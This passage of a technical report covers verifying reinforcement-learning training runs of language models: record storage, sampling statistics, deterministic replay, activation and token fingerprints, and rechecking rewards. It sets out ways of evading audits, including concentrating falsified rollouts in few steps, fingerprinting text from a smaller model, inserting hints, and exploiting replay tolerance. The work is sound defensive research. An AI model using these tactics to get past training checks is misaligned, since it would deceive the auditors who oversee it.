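A developer can commit to seeds for the environment as well as the policy. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a replay test for simulated environments. The verifier resets the environment with the recorded seed, repeats each recorded action and requires the resulting state, reward and end-of-episode signals to match the log exactly. Passing this test shows that the environment could have produced the log but, according to the paper, not that the logging program accurately recorded what happened during training. A software agent's environment would need a frozen image for such a test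 to work.

### What the record would take up

Most of the record is small. The fingerprints in the table below are compact summaries of the model's internal values, which a verifier can use to test which model processed a text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the full internal values for a model with 8 billion parameters would take 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens, or 268 terabytes over the example run.

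| Part of the record | Size | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 bytes per token | 131 GB |
| Token probabilities | 4 bytes per token | 131 GB |
| Fingerprints | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 264 GB |
| Rewards | 4 bytes per rollout | 16 MB |
| Hashes of the rollouts | 32 bytes per rollout | 131 MB |
| Weights after every step, in 16 bits | 2 bytes per parameter | 64 TB |
| Full optimiser state after every step | 12 bytes per parameter | 384 TB |

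If the developer discarded three of every four rollouts, the first five rows would be four times as large, totaling about 2.1 terabytes, which is still small compared with the weights.

The optimiser state needs 12 bytes per parameter because the trainer normally keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages used by Adam, the usual optimiser. The generator's 16-bit weights are rounded from the 32-bit copy. ReplayAudit's checkpoints also include the random-number generator's state, the step counter, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, since a replay can go wrong if any of these is missing. A reinforcement-learning checkpoint would need one more item, the queue of finished rollouts waiting for the trainer.

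Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 terabytes costs about $50,000 a year. At that rate, storing the example run's tokens, probabilities and fingerprints would cost about $325 a year, its 16-bit weights about $40,000 and its full states about $237,000. Keeping every full state for a year would therefore cost more than the training run itself, which would cost at most about $140,000.

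The developer can save full states less often, but the verifier then has to replay more updates. If the last saved state is from step 600, the verifier has to repeat 38 updates to check the one at step 638. The table assumes that the verifier replays each of its 20 randomly chosen steps separately.

| Full state saved every | Storage | Updates replayed to check 20 random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 384 TB | 20 |
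| 10 steps | 38.4 TB | about 110 |
| 50 steps | 7.7 TB | about 510 |

With the sparsest schedule, checking 2% of the steps takes about half as much computation as all the run's updates. A verifier could reduce this by replaying overlapping stretches only once.

Another way to save storage is to sample during the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a version where the developer keeps everything for a limited window of steps. At the end of each window, the developer freezes the record, a newly revealed seed or beacon value determines the samples, and the developer has to supply the evidence before deleting anything. A 50-step window of full states would take 19 terabytes in the example run. The developer would face about 20 deadlines during the run, and a late answer would count as a failure. They have not worked out the security guarantees of this version, and their figures for a single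 audit at the end do not apply to it.

Making the record adds little to the training time. In the ReplayAudit tests, hashing the state added at most 0.74% to each step, and committing to it and saving checkpoints added at most another 0.20%. Forcing the chips to give repeatable results added much more, from 13% to 77% depending on the model and the length of the text.

### Storing only the weights that change

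The developer could store far less than the 64 terabytes of 16-bit weights by saving only what changed at each step. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models during the first five steps of reinforcement learning and found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the 16-bit weights changed per step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied models of up to 7 billion parameters over 400 steps and found that about 1% of the weights changed in an average step and less than 2% in the worst.

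The cause is rounding. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, has so few digits that a weight near 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates because larger updates make it unstable. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update moves the weight by about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small updates in the meantime.

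Researchers developed this technique to send new weights to generators faster, but it also suits an audit because it reproduces the weights exactly. Miahi and Belilovsky store the position and new value of each changed weight rather than the difference from its old value, because adding rounded differences could introduce errors, and a single wrong bit would change the hash. In live runs with 7-billion-parameter models, their patches averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full weights. Jiang and colleagues applied their own bit-exact patches to models with up to a trillion parameters.

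At the same ratio, a patch for the example policy would be about 490 megabytes, and 1,000 patches would take up 0.49 terabytes. Adding a full 16-bit copy every 50 steps would bring the total to about 1.8 terabytes. To recover the weights from step 637, the verifier would load the copy from step 600 and apply 37 patches, without any training computation.

Patches save little space when storing the full optimiser state. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one run only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an update, while 99.4% of the 16-bit ones did. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter model only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32 bits also changed in 16 bits. The developer could therefore use little storage to keep the 16-bit weights for every step, which a verifier needs to check rollouts. To let the verifier check updates, the developer would also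 have to save full states at intervals.

The savings also depend on storing patches between consecutive steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares models before and after their whole course of reinforcement learning, and in one of them only 36.3% of the 16-bit weights were unchanged. A patch between two distant checkpoints of such a model would cover most of its weights.

### How many checks are enough

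Suppose that the developer falsified a fraction f of the items in the record. A randomly chosen check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching it is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Fraction falsified | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

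The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of rollouts when the sample is a small part of that total, so 459 checks would be enough for 4 million rollouts or 4 billion. Reading 459 rollouts of the example run would take one H800 chip about 13 minutes at 30% of its peak speed, and reading 4,603 would take a little over two hours. Loading the weights would add more time, because 459 random rollouts would come from about 370 different versions of the policy.

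Choosing f is the difficult part. In the example run, 1% is 40,960 rollouts and 0.1% is 4,096. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a deviation from their design could still benefit an adversary, and the answer for reinforcement learning probably depends on what the developer wants to hide. Falsifying 4,096 rollouts would barely affect a claim about total compute, but it could be enough to teach the model a narrow, forbidden skill.

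A small sample will probably miss a single altered step. If the verifier checks 20 of the 1,000 steps, it has a 2% chance of picking the altered one, and it would need to check 990 for a 99% chance. The ReplayAudit paper gives a similar calculation for a smaller run: checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding at least one bad step if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

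A simple limit on each update would reduce the harm that one step could do. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that Adam cannot move a weight by more than a fixed multiple of the learning rate in one step, whatever the gradients are. The multiple is about 1.41 with settings common in language-model training, ignoring weight decay (a separate shrinking of the weights). At a learning rate of 0.000003, changing a weight of 0.01 by 10% would take at least 236 steps. A verifier with the 32-bit weights from consecutive steps could subtract them to look for jumps above the limit, without replaying any training. A developer that wanted the 10% change would then have to falsify at least 236 steps, and checking 20 random steps would catch it more than 99% of the time. The limit would not stop smaller changes to billions of weights at once, which might still alter the model's behaviour.

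### What counts as one item

The fraction f depends on the unit that the verifier samples.

| Unit | Number in the example run | What checking it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 32.8 billion | Whether the policy would plausibly have written it |
| Rollout | 4.1 million | The whole text and its reward |
| Group | 256,000 | The advantages, which depend on all 16 rewards |
| Step | 1,000 | The batch, the discarded rollouts and the weight update |

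Sampling single tokens saves little computation, since a model must process all the tokens before a given token to compute its probability. Such a sample can also cover less than its size suggests, because checking 459 tokens from the same rollout gives a verifier almost no information about the other 4.1 million rollouts.

Groups are more useful, but how many the verifier needs depends on how the fraud is spread. If the developer falsified 1% of all rollouts at random, about 15% of groups would contain at least one falsified rollout, and sampling 29 groups would give a 99% chance of finding one. If it falsified every rollout in 1% of the groups, the verifier would need to sample 459 groups, or 7,344 rollouts, for the same chance.

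Sampling steps first, and then rollouts within those steps, reduces how often the verifier must load weights but makes concentrated fraud harder to find. Suppose a verifier chooses 20 steps at random and checks 23 rollouts from each. Against fraud spread evenly over 1% of the run's rollouts, this works as well as 460 checks across the whole run. But if the developer had falsified every rollout in ten steps, also 1% of the total, the verifier would have only about an 18% chance of picking any of those steps. The developer would know the sampling method and could concentrate its fraud this way. A mixed sample, with some rollouts from all over the run and some steps checked in full, would be harder to evade.

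### Looking harder at suspicious steps

In stratified sampling, the verifier divides the record into parts and checks some more heavily than others. ReplayAudit ranks steps by the change in reported loss and the size of the weight update. It takes 80% of its sample from the top 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps. In a 100-step fine-tuning run with five steps at four times the agreed learning rate, it needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, compared with 37 for a uniform sample, and audit time fell by 49%. With ten such steps, it needed 6 checks instead of 20, and audit time fell by 67%.

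The method did worse when the provider skipped updates. None of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the verifier needed 46 checks instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers set these sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, which a real verifier would not know. A dishonest developer could also report smooth figures to keep its altered steps out of the top 15%.

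For reinforcement learning, a verifier might give extra attention to steps where the average reward jumped, the mix of graders changed or an unusually large share of the 16-bit weights moved. It can calculate that share from the stored patches instead of relying on reported figures. The verifier should also check some discarded rollouts, because a developer could hide selective choices among them. Fanucci and El Hassani audit 15% of the groups they do not use for training. If 20 groups were falsified, an audit at that rate would miss all of them about 4% of the time.

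### When honest checks fail

These calculations assume that an honest item always passes. If each honest item fails its check with probability q, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is one in 10,000, a sample of 459 items raises a false alarm 4.5% of the time, and a sample of 4,603 does so 37% of the time. If one failure is enough to fail the audit, a verifier who takes a larger sample to catch smaller frauds will also accuse more honest developers.

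The verifier can allow a certain number of failures instead. Suppose one honest rollout in 1,000 fails the check, and the verifier checks 2,000 rollouts. An honest developer would have about 2 failures. A developer that had falsified 1% of its rollouts would have about 22, assuming the test detects every falsified one. If the verifier rejects the run only after more than 8 failures, it makes the wrong decision less than 0.1% of the time in either case.

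This works because the fraud is ten times as common as honest failures. If the developer had falsified only 0.1% of its rollouts, it would have about 4 failures and pass 98% of the time. To distinguish that developer from an honest one with a 1% chance of error either way, the verifier would need roughly 32,000 checks, about seven times the 4,603 needed with a perfect test. Reducing honest failures can therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

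Failures by honest participants can also cluster, which makes the calculation too optimistic. An early version of Fanucci and El Hassani's test, which turned random numbers into tokens differently, rejected 55 of 64 honest groups on instruction-following tasks. In another early version, the software sometimes miscounted its position in the text when a machine ran short of memory, so honest participants with smaller graphics cards failed more often. A verifier would need to measure the failure rate separately for each kind of task and machine, using runs it knows to be honest.

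A different problem is that hardware faults occasionally make chips produce wrong results without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example run takes 12,000 to 47,000 chip-hours, so it might have anywhere from none to about five. Repeating the check would not clear the developer, because the recorded result is wrong and every correct replay will disagree with it. A dishonest developer could try to pass off a deliberate change as a hardware error. Telling the two apart is number 9 of the 13 open problems, and the first step would be to measure how these errors are distributed on current chips.

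## Can a verifier tell that the rollouts came from the stated model?

A verifier who has the weights, prompt and seed behind a rollout can run the policy again and compare the two texts, but even an honest developer may fail this test. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model picked the most likely token at every position, which removes chance from the sampling, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

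### Why the same inputs can give different text

Rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab showed that when a model generates text, the usual cause of differences between runs is not that a graphics chip's parallel cores can finish in an unpredictable order, though people often blame this. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical bit for bit.

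The order changes because the generator processes many rollouts at once, as a batch. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, divides the work according to the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the parts. Both methods are valid, but their rounding differs. The batch size depends on what else the generator was processing then, which the record of a single rollout would not normally show.

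Results also vary between types of chip and versions of the software. Most of these differences are harmless because they change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, and the two rollouts diverge.

### Exact replay

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, was the hardest operation to convert. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores were free. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A verifier with the same chips and software could then require an exact match, so a developer could not hide a change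 within a margin of error.

Deterministic generation is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% on workloads typical of reinforcement learning. (SGLang and vLLM are widely used programs for generating text.) Even if that slowdown applied to every chip-hour of the example run, it would add at most about $48,000 to the cost. LMSYS also made the trainer deterministic and ran the same reinforcement learning twice on a model with 8 billion parameters. The two runs produced identical curves, which suggests that a verifier could in principle replay a small run from end to end.

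*LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. That is a serious problem for a company serving customers, but less so for a training run in which every rollout has to be repeatable anyway. For such runs, *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster ordinary kernels and pads the batches so that the kernels always divide the work in the same way. It raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant generation on three large models.

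Batch invariance alone is not enough for a cheap check. The generator writes one token at a time, whereas the verifier wants to read the finished rollout in parallel, and the two procedures can round differently. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether they gave exactly the same scores for every possible next token:

| Software | Model | Matches across batch sizes | Matches between writing and reading |
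|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton attention | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Vosti | Both | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

With the SGLang set-up in the third row, a verifier who wants an exact match must generate each sampled rollout again token by token, which is slower than reading it. The fourth row shows that a mode can work perfectly on one model and fail on another. Vosti, the researchers' own software, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The researchers also proved mathematically that Vosti's scheduling and kernels cannot change the result, provided that the compiler translates the kernels correctly. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast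 as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones.

The results still match only on the same type of chip. Gensyn's *Verde* includes a library meant to produce identical bits on different hardware, so the verifier would not have to buy the same machines as the developer. Qin and colleagues note that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model, so at least one large developer has already accepted some of the overhead of repeatability.

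### Fingerprints of internal values

When an exact match isn't possible, the verifier can compare the model's internal values and allow for rounding. TOPLOC, the system by Ong and colleagues behind the fingerprint sizes in the example run's storage budget, does this for every 32 tokens. The generator takes the model's last-layer output for those tokens, about 131,000 values in a model with 8 billion parameters, and keeps the 128 largest. Rounding is least likely to push large values off the list.

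Storing both the positions and the values would take a lot of space, so TOPLOC encodes them together as a polynomial. For example, if it kept only three values, 3 at position 1, 7 at position 2 and 21 at position 4, the polynomial x² + x + 1 would pass through all three points, and the developer would record only its three coefficients. The verifier runs the model on the same text, finds the largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At position 4 it gets 21, which it can compare with its own value. At position 3, which was not on the developer's list, it gets 13, which is unrelated to the real value there. With 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. Another 2 bytes hold a number used to shorten the positions, for a total of 258 bytes.

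The verifier then counts how many of the values differ in rough size and measures the smaller differences among the rest. Ong and colleagues set the limits for an honest result by measuring these differences across chips and attention kernels, and found that they grew only slowly with the length of the text. In their tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed smaller changes, such as some forms of quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits). The paper's alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the internal values by a random matrix known to both sides, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between them. On Llama 3.1 8B, it needed half as many bytes as TOPLOC to detect the same change.

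Each reinforcement-learning step changes only about 1% of the policy's 16-bit weights, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC has difficulty detecting small weight updates. A fingerprint may therefore identify the model but not its version. In a run like INTELLECT-2, a contributor could skip a download by generating rollouts with old weights. Miahi and Belilovsky, who used a different fingerprint in their live runs, state that it prevents contributors from using outdated checkpoints. Whether it does would depend on how outdated the checkpoint was, since the fingerprint has to tolerate some numerical drift between machines. Exact replay tolerates no drift, so it is better suited to detecting old weights.

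A larger gap is that a fingerprint does not show who or what chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could run the stated model over any text and record valid fingerprints. A pass shows only that the stated model produces the recorded internal values when it reads the text. The text could have come from a smaller model, a stronger model or a person.

### Recomputing the token choices

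Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' other method, tests the choice of tokens. The policy gives every possible token a score, and most generation software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can repeat the draw.

Suppose the policy gives token A a score of 2.0 and token B a score of 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 to A and 2.6 to B. B should be chosen, because its total is 4.1 and A's is 2.1. If the developer's record shows A, the divergence is 2.0, which rounding would not normally explain. If the totals had been 4.100 and 4.099, rounding could easily have led the developer and the verifier to different tokens, but the divergence would be only 0.001. The verifier averages this divergence over many tokens and compares it with the average from runs it knows to be honest.

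At each position, the verifier feeds the model the recorded text rather than the tokens the model would have chosen, so that one near-tie between tokens doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched, but even a 2% mismatch rate would leave only a 13% chance of regenerating 100 tokens without an error, and practically no chance with 8,000.

Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens with each of nine set-ups per model, some honest and some deliberately wrong. They then measured how many tokens the verifier needed to tell the two apart almost every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were roughly these:

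| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Stored attention values in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 tokens | Does not test this |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand tokens | Does not test this |

Internal values give a much stronger signal because they differ even when the chosen token is the same. But the rollouts of the example run have 8,000 tokens each, so Token-DiFR could test each rollout separately for all four changes. It also needs only the tokens and the seed in the record.

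Without a shared seed, a verifier can still calculate how probable the recorded tokens were on average. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needed five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantisation. They also fooled it easily by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its average matched the honest model's. Detection then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

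### INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0

Two live training runs have used tests of this kind on rollouts from strangers. In INTELLECT-2, run over two weeks in 2025, contributors did about 4.5 times as many operations as the trainer, so most of the computation took place on machines that the organisers did not control. Jaghouar and colleagues describe several checks by trusted machines called validators:

- The contributor sends a TOPLOC fingerprint with every rollout, and the validator recomputes the internal values by reading the text.
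- The rollout must reach the maximum length or stop at an end marker to which the policy gave a probability above 0.1. This keeps contributors from cutting answers short to save work.
- The probabilities of the chosen tokens must look normal. When a model samples its own text, most chosen tokens have probabilities near 1. When a smaller model writes the text and the large one only reads it, a second cluster appears near 0.
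- A formula based on the contributor's address, the step and the number of earlier submissions determines which prompts it receives, so it cannot pick easy ones.
- The files must have the right format, and reported rewards must lie within a plausible range.

Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Validators checked only a random sample of the submissions and usually finished within a minute. The trainer had a full batch of checked rollouts about 22 minutes after new weights went out in the run with shorter answers, and after about 29 minutes in the run with longer answers. If a file failed, the network rejected it, then expelled and fined the contributor. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so their results show that the checks were fast enough to use, but not how much cheating they stopped or how many honest contributors they punished.

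Prime Intellect later paid contributors to generate training data in a project called SYNTHETIC-2. It reports 37 penalties over 4 million samples and gives this as a false-positive rate of 0.000925%. At that rate, checking all the rollouts of the example run would raise about 38 false alarms, and checking 1% would usually raise none. If validators checked only some of the samples, the rate per check would be higher. Checking typically took a twenty-fifth as much computation as repeating the generation. The company also added a test of the random draws. Its earlier project, INTELLECT-2, had no such test, so a contributor could have generated several answers to its assigned prompt with the right model and submitted whichever it liked.

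Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a later open network that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Contributors generate rollouts in windows of about six minutes. Validators check a sample of these rollouts in the next window, while the trainer is already learning from them. A cheating contributor can therefore influence one window of training before the network catches it, whereas INTELLECT-2 trained only on files that had passed its checks.

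The grail fingerprint uses 4 bytes per token, half as many as TOPLOC. For each token, the contributor takes the 32 largest internal values and replaces each with a whole number from −15 to 15 on a logarithmic scale. The contributor then multiplies each one by a random number from −127 to 127 and adds up the results. The validator repeats this calculation at 16 positions and accepts a difference between the two sums of at most 50 early in the text and up to 100 later.

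Templar Research calculates that a blind guess would pass at one position 0.16% of the time, and at all 16 with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁴⁸. This assumes that every possible sum is equally likely, but sums of random products cluster around zero, so a contributor who always answered zero would pass at a given position more than 1% of the time. The probability of passing at all 16 is then nearer to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which still rules out guessing.

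In the early deployment, some contributors cheated by writing their answers with a smaller model and running the correct one over the finished text to obtain valid fingerprints. Processing finished text takes far less compute than generating it, so a provider gains a lot from this trick when the saving is like the one in SYNTHETIC-2. Karvonen and colleagues had argued that the gain would be small because the provider has to run the correct model anyway. Other contributors altered the first few tokens of an answer to insert a hint or the solution itself, then had the correct model continue from there. This made answers much shorter because the model no longer had to reason.

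Templar Research responded by checking the probabilities of the chosen tokens, both over the whole answer and near its beginning. The most useful measure was the 10th percentile of these probabilities, because text from another model contains many tokens to which the correct model assigns low probability. This check sometimes flags honest rollouts, so the network bans a contributor only if a large share of its sample fails, whereas a failed fingerprint leads to an immediate ban of about two hours. The team says it has not formally ruled out some other attacks, including speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

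### When the developer runs everything

A regulator would check the coordinator rather than the contributors. The coordinator owns the weights, writes the software and may have different reasons to cheat.

All the tests described so far require someone to run the model. A developer that refused to hand over its weights could let the verifier use them on a cluster that both sides trusted, or supply a cryptographic proof. Proofs are still very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 245 days for one rollout of 8,000 tokens. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the computation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it proved five of 163 pieces, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. Preparing the proof still took 13.9 hours for a single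 inference, mostly spent running a version of the model converted to whole numbers. That version rounds differently from the policy that generated the rollouts, so the verifier would again have to allow for small differences.

Contributors and developers also have different motives for cheating. A contributor cheats to save computation, so a test is good enough if it makes cheating take as much computation as honest work. A developer might instead want a particular text in the record, for example to teach the policy something forbidden while claiming that it learned from its own attempts. The developer would willingly spend computation on this and could run the policy on the planted text to get valid fingerprints, so only a test of the token choices would expose the text.

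Even a shared seed leaves the developer some freedom unless the replay is exact. If up to 2% of tokens can honestly differ, a rollout of 8,000 tokens has as many as 160 places where the developer could choose between nearly tied tokens. With ten two-way choices, the developer could generate 1,024 rollouts and keep the one it preferred. Ten mismatches would not stand out when up to 160 are allowed. This partly undoes the protection of using a seed the developer cannot choose. A narrower tolerance would leave fewer choices, and bitwise replay would leave none.

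The width of the tolerance also depends on which set-ups count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that one standard software library differed from the others by about as much as storing attention values in 8 bits did, and they left that library out of their main baseline for one of the models. A dishonest developer could insist on an unusually noisy set-up to get a wider tolerance, so the agreement would have to name the chips and software in advance. The verifier might be able to confirm them from the rounding errors, because *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that these are distinctive enough to identify the system that ran the model. A developer that kept its infrastructure secret might object to the tests because they could reveal it.

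If a rollout passes an exact replay with a seed from a public beacon, the verifier knows that it is the text the stated policy would have written. The test gives no information about rollouts missing from the record.

### Mixtures of experts and long rollouts

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding error can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result by much more than the error itself. Some systems also limit how many tokens from one batch can go to each expert, so a token's route depends on the other rollouts in the batch.

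Karvonen and colleagues saw the effect in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. When the provider and the verifier used different Nvidia chips, Token-DiFR in its standard form could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With the same chips and software on both sides, it detected all the changes they tried within a few thousand tokens. Fingerprints also had to be larger when the chips differed. To detect 8-bit attention values almost every time, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token on different chips but only about 0.6 on matching ones, while Activation-DiFR needed about 7 and 0.3, respectively.

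Exact replay avoids the problem if both sides have the same chips, and it now works for at least some of these models. SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models in September 2025. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* now lists DeepSeek-R1 and a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model among those tested with its own mode, which is still in beta. Where exact replay isn't possible, a developer could record which experts processed each token. The verifier could then use the same experts, while checking that they scored at or near the top in its own calculation. For a model with 48 layers that uses eight experts in each, at one byte per choice, the record would add 384 bytes per token. Over the example run, that is 12.6 terabytes, nearly 100 times as much as the tokens themselves.

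Long rollouts by software agents add further sources of variation. A generator stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid reprocessing it for each new token. While the agent waits for a tool, the generator may delete these results to free memory and recompute them later in larger pieces. Qin and colleagues tested the reuse of stored results for the beginning of a text. On Llama, vLLM's default mode matched a fresh computation in only 3 of 14 cases, and even the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang had some mismatches on Gemma.

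If new weights arrive in the middle of a rollout, the generator may keep using stored results from the old weights. No single version of the policy would then reproduce the recorded probabilities, so the record would have to show whether the generator recomputed them when the weights changed. None of these tests covers text returned by tools, which the policy read but did not generate.

The published tests used much shorter texts than a frontier agent produces. Karvonen and colleagues generated at most 512 tokens per prompt, and INTELLECT-2 limited outputs to about 32,000 tokens and did not use tools. Lambert estimates millions of tokens for software agents. TOPLOC's errors grow slowly with length, and grail-v0 allows a wider tolerance for later tokens, but nobody has shown how wide the tolerance must be after a million tokens and hundreds of tool calls.

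## Can the rewards be checked?

Even if the stated policy generated every rollout, a developer can change what the policy learns by changing the rewards. One false reward shifts the advantages of all the rollouts in its group.

A verifier might ask whether the developer computed the rewards as declared, or whether the rewards measure what the developer intended. The verifier can answer only the first question by rerunning the grader. Suppose a grader should accept only 77 but accepts any answer ending in those digits. Every rerun will confirm a reward of 1 for the answer 277, and the policy will learn from that reward.

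### Rules and test suites

Rule-based graders are the easiest to check. The developer commits to the program before the run, and the verifier reruns it on sampled rollouts. The commitment needs to cover the program's settings as well as its name. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems, reworded them without changing their meaning, and tested four widely used graders on them. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. A full stop or line break after the answer often caused a rejection. Two of the graders were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. A developer that committed to the library but not to its settings could later pick the settings that gave the rewards it wanted.

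The developer also has to declare what happens when the grader returns no result. One of Xin's four graders failed to process 12.7% of the correct answers, although it accepted all the others. A system that gives such answers a reward of 0 will produce different advantages from one that discards them. Xin stopped any comparison that took more than five seconds and recorded timeouts and crashes separately from rejections. A training record could also list these failures separately.

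For programming tasks, the grader runs a test suite, and the result can depend on the machine around it. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 archived verdicts on fixes for real software faults. The fixes came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. They ran each test suite three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one, always without network access. Only two verdicts varied between identical runs. Another 23, or 1.19%, came out the same in all six runs but differed from the archive:

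| Cause of the difference | Verdicts | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had revised the list of required tests | 7 | Committing to the test list |
| The tests fetched a page from the internet | 9 | Recording the page |
| Unknown, all on one task | 7 | Unclear; the difference disappeared on a second machine |

These differences would make a strict audit unfair. In a sample of 459 rewards, an honest developer with a mismatch rate of 1.19% would have about five mismatches, and a developer that had falsified another 1% would have about ten. Fixing the first two causes would reduce the honest rate to 0.36%. The mismatches came from only four tasks, so a developer could screen for unstable tasks by running a known correct solution several times before training. When Ding and colleagues used rebuilt versions of the container images, 16 verdicts changed. The developer should therefore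 commit to the finished image, because rebuilding it later from the same instructions may give a different result.

Unscreened training tasks could be less stable than this benchmark. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research on large software projects in which 2% to 16% of test failures were flaky, meaning the same test could both pass and fail on unchanged code.

Cutting off the network makes tests easier to repeat but can make the grader reject correct work. Some tests download software packages that the submitted program needs. A developer could store the reference solution's packages in advance, but another correct solution may need a different version. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 tasks, selected because the reference solution changed a package. The reference solution passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed. All six passed once the researchers added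 the packages those solutions had requested. The sample cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that testing a grader that relies on stored packages with only the reference solution is not enough.

Time limits can also cause mismatches when nobody has cheated. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) proposes a study that would save each test's status and duration, then recompute the rewards under simulated slowdowns. A verifier could use the same record to recompute the reward exactly from the recorded duration, then rerun the program to check whether that duration was plausible. For example, a program recorded as exceeding a ten-second limit should not finish in two seconds on the same type of machine.

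### Reward models

A reward model is a fixed network, so the developer can commit to its weights and the verifier can run it again on the recorded text. If the reward model is the same size as the policy, scoring a sample of rollouts takes about as much computation as a forward pass of the policy over the same rollouts.

Rounding can matter more for fractional scores than for pass-or-fail grades, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If rounding lowers the first score by a thousandth, to 0.500, its advantage falls to 0.58. The verifier should therefore require exact replay where possible. Otherwise, it can check that the recorded scores are within a narrow margin of its own and then compute the advantages from the recorded scores. A dishonest developer could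 still use that margin to reorder rollouts with nearly equal scores.

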